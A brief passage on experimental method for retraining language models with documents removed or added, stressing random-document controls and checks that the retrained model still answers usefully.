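Removing or adding any data can change a behavior, so each test needs a comparison that removes or adds an equal number of random documents. Researchers also have to check that the retrained model still gives usable answers, because a model that has stopped acting as an assistant, like the one in the ethical-frameworks test, can be mistaken for one that has only lost the behavior.
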